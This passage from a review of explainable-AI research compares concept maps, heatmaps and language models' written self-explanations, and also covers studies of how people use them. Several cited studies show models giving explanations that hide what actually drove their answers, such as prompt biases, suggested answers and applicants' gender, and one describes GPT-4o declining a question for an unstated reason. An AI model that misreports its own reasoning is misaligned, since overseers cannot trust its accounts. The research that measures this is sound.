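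Concept explanations and attributions must take the same form to be compared directly. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, ICML 2026) therefore turns concepts into a heatmap. A language model lists visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation network finds them in pictures. ConEx computes a CAV for each attribute and maps where the attribute appears in a new picture. It multiplies this map by an ordinary attribution, which keeps only areas where the concept is present and the attribution is high, then combines the resulting maps into a single heatmap.

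These are some of the scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, given as areas under the curve out of 100. Iterated integrated attributions, a newer method related to integrated gradients, was the strongest competing method.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.0 | 15.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.0 | 9.5 |
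| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 |

ConEx also came first on both scores in all the other combinations of three photograph collections and three convolutional networks. In a separate comparison, adding its concepts to existing methods improved their scores. SHAP's insertion score rose from 47.5 to 57.0, but the score for iterated integrated attributions rose only from 58.4 to 59.0. Concepts seem to improve heatmaps much more when the original scores are low.

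Part of this gain may come from how ConEx sets its weights. Before combining the concept maps, it masks each concept's region and gives more weight to concepts whose masking causes a larger drop in the class probability. The deletion test then masks the highlighted regions and measures the same kind of drop, so ConEx has already used a version of the test to build its map. Using the classifier's reactions in an explanation is legitimate, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar, but the scores don't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the masking. Insertion and deletion scores also test only the final map, so ConEx would get the same scores if it called the yellow beak something else.

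Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. One of its scores, correctness, compares the attribution on each part with the fall in the logit when that part is removed. ConEx scored 0.64, and the best ordinary heatmap scored 0.61. ConEx had some advantage, because it received as its concepts the same five parts that the test scores.

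On this scale, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. A score of 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.28 between a part's attribution and its effect on the logit, compared with 0.22 for the best ordinary heatmap. Concepts made the map slightly more faithful on this test, but it was still a weak guide to which part of the bird mattered most.

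## Do natural-language explanations report what drove the decision?

Deletion tests work for heatmaps because every score belongs to a pixel or word that researchers can remove. A written explanation isn't tied to specific parts of the input in this way, and it often uses words that the input doesn't contain. Researchers therefore change either the input or the explanation and check whether the classifier's answer and stated reasons are still consistent. Most of these tests use text classifiers that generate their own explanations, many of them language models choosing from a fixed set of answers.

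### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests that later work builds on. The first inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

They tried this on sentence pairs from *e-SNLI*, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The classifier answered "neutral" (neither implication nor contradiction) and explained that not all men are tall. When they inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", sensibly, since the man's suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

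Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to four designs of a small language model. For 61–67% of inputs on this task, they found an inserted word that changed the answer, and in about half of those cases the explanation left the word out. They warn against treating this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only one kind of reason. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the classifier rely on a different part of the sentence. An explanation that omits the word may then be faithful.

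Models that wrote the explanation before the answer were not consistently more faithful than the others. This is not very surprising, because their answers could also depend directly on the input.

A language model can also explain its answer by proposing an edit to the input that would reverse that answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for such edits and counts an explanation as faithful only if the edit reverses the model's answer.

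### Rebuilding the input

Atanasova and colleagues' second test builds a new input from the stated reasons alone. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer for the new input.

In one example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second describes them having a chat before going in to work. The classifier labeled the pair "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test turned the two halves of this explanation into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." The classifier predicted that the first of these sentences implies the second, which contradicts its earlier explanation.

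The test needs explanations that follow a template, so it could rebuild only 39–45% of the inputs for this task. The classifier gave a different answer on about a fifth of the rebuilt inputs. On another task, choosing which of two sentences defies common sense, the share was 23–40%. Some of these failures may only reflect the classifier's difficulty with short, artificial sentences. Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation reports what drove the decision, because a reason can be sufficient for an answer without having produced it.

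### Editing the explanation

A third test changes the explanation but not the input. Suppose a language model labels the review "The lobster was superb, but we waited an hour" as positive and generates the explanation that the good food outweighs the long wait. An evaluator edits the explanation to support "negative" by writing that the long wait outweighs the good food, then gives the model the review and the edited explanation in a new session. If the model now outputs "negative", the original explanation counts as faithful.

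Passing the test shows that the explanation can influence the answer when it is in the prompt. But a model whose answers follow any text in its prompt would always pass, even with invented explanations, and a model that doesn't change a clearly correct answer would fail even if its explanation was accurate.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared this test with a second measure of faithfulness, which averages three checks. One check removes important keywords from the input and tests whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of that disagreement arises because the paper counted only the top quarter of scores on the second measure as faithful, while the editing test has no fixed quota. Even so, researchers using different measures could reach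 opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

The main experiment compared explanations from different sources by adding them to the worked examples in a prompt. In sarcasm detection, examples without explanations gave an average accuracy of 58.7%. Adding the model's own explanations lowered this to 55.6%, while adding explanations from another language model raised it to 80–81%. Across six tasks, choosing a model's most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

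These results show how useful the explanations are to a model, not whether they describe what drove a decision. The examples were questions the model had answered wrongly, and the explanations justified the correct answers instead of the model's own.

### Biased prompts

In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead supported whichever answer they had chosen. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) extended the work from three kinds of bias to nine.

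In later experiments, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also estimate that 217 of 1,000 papers on written reasoning from 2024 and 2025 rely on that reasoning as an account of what the model computed.

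Tests with hints can overstate the problem. Sun notes that a model may leave out an influential hint because it has limited room for its reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that a model may not recognise the bias, so it shouldn't be expected to report it. Either could explain the omission, but the reader still wouldn't learn about a cause of the answer.

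### Comparing stated reasons with real effects

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts that explanations cite with the concepts that change the answer. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants for a nursing job was better, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

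The method measures each concept's effect by how far the probabilities of the answers move when the concept changes. If answer *k* has probability *p*ₖ before the change and *q*ₖ after it, the effect is

effect = Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

which is 0 when nothing moves. For gender, the probabilities of choosing the older and younger applicants went from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The share of explanations that cited gender was 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities, effect and share of citations, over all the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly.

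In another question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to choose who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
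| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o declined to choose between the men and explained that their actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Declining was reasonable, but the explanation gave the wrong reason for it. The researchers suspect that safety training led the model to decline because the question mentioned social groups.

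Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The ranking is uncertain because GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 has a 90% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. A higher score also doesn't mean that the omissions are less harmful. GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other concept, but the model's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs.

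The method improves on inserting single words by changing whole concepts while keeping the question natural, and by collecting 50 responses to each version. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that repeated runs are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The method's main weakness is that it uses another language model to find the concepts and edit the questions, and that model sometimes makes mistakes. The method also has trouble with some correlated concepts.

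### What newer models do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests built on planted biases and reasoning errors become less informative as models improve, because better models stop making those mistakes. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, who differs in at most two features, such as age. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is

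gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An improvement from 70% to 80% gives 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, because the explanation removed a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11–37%. They helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A good general justification for the answer can't account for that difference, so the explanations probably contained some information about how the particular model decides.

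This is the best evidence in favour of self-explanations, but nearly two-thirds of the prediction errors remained even with the best explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

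Mayne and colleagues think misleading explanations arise mostly because models struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people being compared differed in education. Differences in race or sex had almost no effect, so hidden social bias was not the main source of misleading explanations.

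### Self-consistency and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose one part of a network labels a review negative because of the long wait, while another part writes "the wait was too long" because people often complain about waiting. Changing the wait in the review would change both the label and the explanation, even though the network produced them separately. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but it therefore doesn't guarantee it.

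The objection is strongest against the editing test, which shows only that a model responds to text in its prompt. It is weaker against *Walk the Talk?* because the claim "the long wait lowered the rating" is about a cause, and changing the wait tests it directly, whichever part of the network produced the sentence. However, such a test can't confirm an explanation of the steps between the cause and the answer, because it doesn't reveal them.

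Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely different results. To examine more closely how a model uses its input, they also proposed CC-SHAP, which calculates a Shapley value for every input word twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two sets. If "blue" contributed strongly to the answer "contradiction" but hardly at all to the explanation "A man is not a tall person", the mismatch would lower the score. They don't claim that CC-SHAP settles the question, and attributions would in any case show only which words mattered, not how the model used them.

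### Looking for the stated concepts inside the model

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) responds to this objection by testing an explanation against the model's activations. For a classifier, the method first uses a language model to list which concepts from a fixed set the explanation names. It then finds a CAV for each concept by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It removes increasing amounts of this vector from the activations and fits a line to the resulting probability of the model's answer. The slope measures the concept's importance, and slopes that could easily be due to chance count as zero. The faithfulness score is the share of named concepts that matter by this measure.

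For example, an explanation might attribute a news article's "business" label to its mentions of a company, share prices and a government. If removing the first two concepts affects the classifier's answer and removing the third doesn't, the score is 2/3.

These are the average scores for explanations of correct answers, on news articles and legal documents:

| Model | News articles | Legal documents |
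|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger models didn't consistently give more faithful explanations. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, explanations of correct answers scored higher than explanations of wrong ones. Unfaithful explanations often named business concepts when the model had answered "world news", or the reverse.

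The method checks only the concepts that an explanation names, so an explanation can get a perfect score for citing one minor reason while leaving out the main one. GPT-3.5's omission of gender, for instance, wouldn't lower its score. A score of 96% therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is 96% complete. The method also has the same entanglement problem as CAVs, since a vector for "company" may partly represent the whole "business" class. Sun makes the related point that tests on activations depend on assumptions about which internal states and concepts are relevant.

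Bhan and colleagues also used *NeuroFaith* on two-step questions, such as naming the country of the director of the film *Persona*. An explanation counts as faithful if it names a director that the method can also detect in the activations. By adding a "faithfulness" direction to the activations, they made 9–11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful by this measure. The improvement is modest, and they judged it with the same method they had used to find the direction.

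Sun trained language models to produce reasoning that scored better on one faithfulness measure and found that the gains didn't reliably carry over to other measures. Some of the measures edit the reasoning, as in the editing test. Another makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Sun concludes that researchers should report several measures because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness. This seems right, and so calling an explanation "more faithful" is incomplete without saying which test was used.

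Attributions can help a model write more faithful explanations. Sun and colleagues gave a text generator the input words that an attribution method had marked as important, and its explanations did better on the inserted-word test. But that result compares written explanations only with each other. None of these studies scored both written explanations and attributions with the same test on the same classifier, so they don't show which are more faithful.

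### Errors from putting attributions into words

When a language model puts a classifier's attributions into words, researchers can check each claim against both the attributions and the classifier. Kamalov (2026) did both in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The classifier predicts whether a person with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses six kinds of data, including brain scans, genetic tests and memory tests. Kamalov hid up to four of them, as if a clinic had not done the tests, and compared five ways of handling the gaps. Four language models then turned the attributions, which were Shapley values, into 51,200 short reports for doctors.

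Some errors were already in the attributions before any text was written. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to missing data. This can be faithful to the classifier, because its output may depend on the values used to fill the gaps, but it is misleading as evidence about the patient. The amount also depended on the baseline. When the same average values filled the gaps and served as the baseline, the missing data got no attribution, just as black pixels get none with a black baseline. When the baseline was a sample of real patients, the missing data got about 18%.

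The reports repeated these errors. They were more likely to cite a test that nobody had done when the missing data had received more attribution. Some also described a missing scan as unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, although that contribution came from a filled-in value.

Other errors came from the writing itself. Kamalov had Claude Fable 5.1 examine 50 reports by the three smaller language models, and a physician confirmed its findings. In 27 of them, at least one claim reversed the direction of an effect or got a fact about the patient wrong. Even when no data were missing, 3% of the smaller models' reports described some as unavailable.

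The reports also made claims that the attributions couldn't support, about whether doing a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov checked these claims by restoring the hidden data and running the classifier again. With a fixed template for the reports, the results were as follows:

| Language model | Claims about direction that matched the attributions | Claims about missing tests that were right |
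|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.8% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 81.5% |

The best model therefore added almost no errors in direction, so its reports were about as faithful on direction as the attributions they described. But when it wrote without the template, only 17% of its claims about missing tests were right. So a report can repeat every attribution correctly and still mislead a doctor about what the classifier would do with more information.

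Kamalov also tried an automatic checker that returned failed claims to the language model for correction. The checker didn't make claims about direction more accurate, because it missed most of them. In the sampled reports, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model judge found 8,615 about direction alone.

Claims about missing tests did improve, to 69% correct for the smaller models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the checker could determine how the prediction would change because it had the patient's real results for the hidden tests, which a doctor deciding whether to order a test wouldn't have.

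## Do concepts and words help people judge a classifier better than heatmaps?

People can misread or ignore even a faithful explanation, so researchers also test whether explanations improve people's performance. Some studies ask people to predict what a classifier will answer, others to find out what it relies on, and others to make a decision, such as a diagnosis, with its advice. Results differ between these tasks. Many studies also ask which explanations people like or trust, but people often prefer explanations that don't help them.

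### Predicting the classifier's answers

In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict a classifier's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave this task to 1,150 online workers, using three binary classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted similarly shaped leaves into two plant families. The third labelled foxes "kit fox" or "red fox". For the two animal classifiers, half the outputs shown were wrong, so workers couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal.

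In each of three rounds, workers studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures without explanations. During the study phase, one group saw only the outputs, and six groups also saw heatmaps, with a different method for each group. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier. These maps made little difference to workers' accuracy or slightly lowered it, so any benefit from real heatmaps probably came from their content.

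Fel, Picard and colleagues later ran the same test with two concept methods, ACE and their own CRAFT. One CRAFT group saw only example crops of each concept, while another also saw maps of where the concepts appeared. These are the average accuracies over the three rounds, for the concept methods and some of the heatmap methods:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
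| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, examples only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, examples and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Heatmaps can be useful. Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by about 21 points, although workers in the caption experiment had read heatmaps with only 52% accuracy. CRAFT's full explanation raised accuracy by another 12 points. The examples alone were only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so most of CRAFT's lead came from combining concepts with their locations. ACE's concepts were much less helpful than Grad-CAM's heatmaps.

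On the leaves, CRAFT was just over one point ahead of the plain gradient. With only about 30 workers in each group, that difference is too small to favour either method.

None of the explanations helped with foxes. Before CRAFT was tested, Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps fail on such tasks because they show where to look but not what to look for. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That pattern comes from only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

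On the foxes, workers who saw concepts did worse than those who saw no explanation, and were close to guessing. This suggests that missing information about "what" was not the whole problem. The concepts may have failed to help because CRAFT and ACE explain them by showing examples. Given crops of fox ears, the viewer still has to work out which property of the ears matters.

Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts looked coherent to people. Participants saw five crops and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although the gain for experts could easily be due to chance. People can therefore often see what a concept's crops have in common, but the fox results show that coherent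 concepts may not help them predict the classifier's decisions.

### Does a more faithful heatmap help more?

Colin and colleagues found no sign that heatmap methods with better deletion scores helped people more, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Faithfulness may still matter to usefulness, because deletion scores measure it imperfectly and the methods' maps also differ in detail and appearance.

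*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by controlling how correct the heatmaps were. The study used generated wiggly curves with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. Other peaks and valleys in each curve were about as large, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. A simulated classifier always chose the class that matched the added shape. Each of four groups saw heatmaps in which a different share of the highlighted area covered that shape.

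The 200 participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the classifier's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

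Guessing would give 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct were almost useless for this task, and a drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The study was too small to show whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real.

A perfect heatmap didn't help everyone either. Of the 51 people who saw one, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. The heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks and valleys were what mattered. The word "peak" would probably have solved the problem, because the rule was so simple, but the experiment didn't test concept or text explanations.

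People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, although their average accuracy was barely above chance.

The curves are artificial, and real heatmaps can be wrong in ways other than being shifted to one side. But the task resembles byte-level explanation in that viewers can't rely on a lifetime of recognising animals. Errors in an explanation probably matter more when people have no independent way to notice them.

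### Finding what the classifier relies on

People can predict a classifier's answer without fully understanding the reasons for it. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the right pattern. Researchers in other studies therefore ask participants directly which properties a classifier uses.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained a classifier on pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, built from blocks. The animals differ mainly in whether one pair of legs is set inwards or outwards. The researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the class. By changing one property at a time, they confirmed that the classifier relied strongly on the legs, less on colour and less still on block shape. Changing the background or the animal's posture sometimes changed the prediction, but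 in no consistent direction.

The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after removing those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation and judged whether five properties were relevant to the classifier. The first group saw the simplest kind, a grid of 50 pictures arranged by how strongly the classifier favoured each animal. The second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the classifier's output. The third group saw five automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions.

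| Explanation | Correct overall | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. About 81% of those who saw them thought the background mattered, while fewer than half thought the legs did. Many expected to see a relevant property highlighted completely and consistently. One participant objected that if the legs were relevant, only the legs and spine should be marked, but every picture highlighted at least the whole animal.

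The concepts had the same weakness as heatmaps here, because colour and block shape occupy the same pixels and highlighting can't separate them. They were also poor explanations of the classifier. Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE's factorisation to a network with negative activations, and even the five concepts they chose correlated only weakly with the logit. The study is good evidence that some discovered concepts can confuse people, but weak evidence about concepts with clear names. It didn't include ordinary heatmaps, so it can't show whether concepts or heatmaps are worse.

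The picture grid performed well even though it needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Many people who used it still could not detect the colour bias. Some ruled out colour because they found both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, but a property can influence a classifier without deciding every case.

The evidence for named concepts is more encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which people chose concepts to remove from models that resembled concept bottlenecks. The test pictures lacked the correlations that the models had learned in training. Removing the concepts people chose improved the models more than random removal did, and nearly as much as further training. People could act on a concept directly by removing it, but a heatmap gives them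 nothing similar to remove.

### Choosing between answers

People who rely on a classifier usually want to know whether its answer is right, which is a separate question from what produced it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations help people judge this, using 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 experiments. It compared two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and the BagNet network, with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two networks that explain their decisions with prototypes. A prototype is a patch from a training image, and the explanation is that part of the bird in the new image resembles that patch. Prototypes have no names, but like the crops in CRAFT, they let people see what kind of feature the network responds to.

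In one task, workers saw a photograph of a bird with one answer and its explanation, but not the name of the species. They believed 67% of the wrong answers with Grad-CAM, 63% with ProtoTree, 58% with BagNet and 54% with ProtoPNet. Grad-CAM therefore misled workers most often, although the figures varied a great deal between workers.

In a second task, workers saw four possible answers side by side, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. When the network's answer was right, they picked it 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. When the network was wrong, workers using Grad-CAM found the correct species only 26% of the time, so the heatmaps did not help them catch its mistakes.

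These results don't establish that heatmaps are better than prototypes in general. *HIVE* simplified the prototype explanations considerably because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming. For ProtoTree, workers had to make the last two decisions in the tree themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* also hid how strongly each prototype had matched, and showed prototypes separately for each class, which many of the networks don't do. Colin and colleagues add that simplifying an explanation for a test removes complexity that should count against the explanation.

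The workers also judged similarity differently from the networks. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). A person told that two wing patches match may look for a shared pattern when the network matched them on something else.

Even so, people liked having explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. After learning their own scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the explanations.

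### Words and heatmaps on chest x-rays

The workers in *HIVE* knew little about birds, but doctors can check a classifier's advice against their own knowledge. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest x-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 x-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of support: advice alone, or advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both.

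The advice was a single finding, such as "pneumonia", and the participant had to say whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the advice was correct. A text generator trained on reasons from radiologists' reports wrote the explanations. Three radiologists judged the advice and rated how factually correct each explanation was about the x-ray, which didn't measure whether the explanation was faithful to the classifier.

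Participants ranked the four kinds of support after finishing, with 1 as the best rank. The table also gives the average time per x-ray:

| Support | Average preference rank | Seconds per x-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Advice, text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Advice and heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |

On average, participants also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the advice in every case. But participants' own diagnostic accuracy over all the x-rays didn't differ significantly between the four kinds of support.

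When the classifier's advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. This is over-reliance, or agreeing with a classifier when it is wrong. Across all cases, participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time with text explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of support.

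That extra agreement helps when the advice is right. When explanations of correct advice contained many errors, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because they were more likely to accept the advice anyway. Whether text looks better overall therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Here 30% of the advice was wrong, so a gain of about 2.7 points on correct advice would offset the 6.2-point loss on wrong advice. With a more accurate classifier, a smaller gain would be enough. Average accuracy could then favour text even though people missed more of the classifier's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is a large part of why a hospital keeps a doctor involved.

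### When the explanation and the advice disagree

The quality of the explanation affected these results, but better explanations didn't always help. Suppose the system wrongly suggests pneumonia, but its explanation correctly describes a cloudy area in the lower left lung. A doctor who checks the description will find the cloudy area and may accept the wrong diagnosis. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was comparatively accurate, participants agreed with the advice 10.1 points more often with a text explanation than with none.

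Explanations helped most when they were correct when the advice was correct and wrong when it was wrong. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both text and a heatmap than with advice alone, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. Kayser and colleagues think participants used one form to check the other. For example, a sentence about the left lung is easier to doubt if the heatmap highlights the right lung.

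When the explanation and the advice didn't match in this way, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with advice alone. Combined explanations lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case they face, so a hospital that added both forms of explanation couldn't expect the full gain of 6.3 points. It could get that gain only if the explanations became visibly worse whenever the advice was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system works because it does this, highlighting punctuation when it is wrong.

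This also makes fluent text a risk. Training a generator to describe x-rays more accurately might improve its explanations of correct advice, but it could also add more true details in support of wrong advice.

### Concepts that people can correct

Doctors can also correct the scores in a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues tested only corrections taken from a dataset's labels, and Furby and colleagues later tested corrections made by people.

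Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for clinical signs, which they could change. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

Clinicians with heatmaps made the correct diagnosis 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without. With six clinicians in each group, that is 49 correct diagnoses out of 60 against 45. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 on a one-tailed test), and the groups may have differed in skill. The result is consistent with the benefit of combining forms of explanation in CRAFT and on the x-rays, but it adds little evidence. All twelve clinicians had concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts were better than advice alone.

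Seven of the clinicians made 93 corrections in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Corrections generally made the concept scores more accurate, but not the diagnoses. The model's diagnoses apparently didn't always depend on the signs that mattered to the clinicians. Leakage could produce the same result, although the study didn't test for it.

Clinicians agreed with the model on about 82% of the photographs where they left its scores unchanged. Where they corrected the scores, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time, which is closer to its true accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues suggest that making corrections helps people trust a model the right amount. It is at least as likely that clinicians made corrections because they already disagreed with the model.

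In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model identified the cards in a picture, output concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, and suggested a move. Some participants had a model that was correct about 99% of the time, and others had one designed to misread certain cards.

Concept explanations increased agreement with the model. They also raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% with advice alone to 91.0% when the model was accurate, and from 78.1% to 81.4% when it was inaccurate. The gain in accuracy was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), one of several the researchers ran. Letting people correct the concepts increased agreement further but produced no significant gain in accuracy. So agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy as a measure of success, as it was with text on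 the x-rays.

Corrections can work better in other settings. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose users improved its recommendations by 20–47% by editing the concepts that described their interests. Users know their own interests best, whereas a clinician can misjudge a sign in a photograph.

### Concept explanations for melanoma

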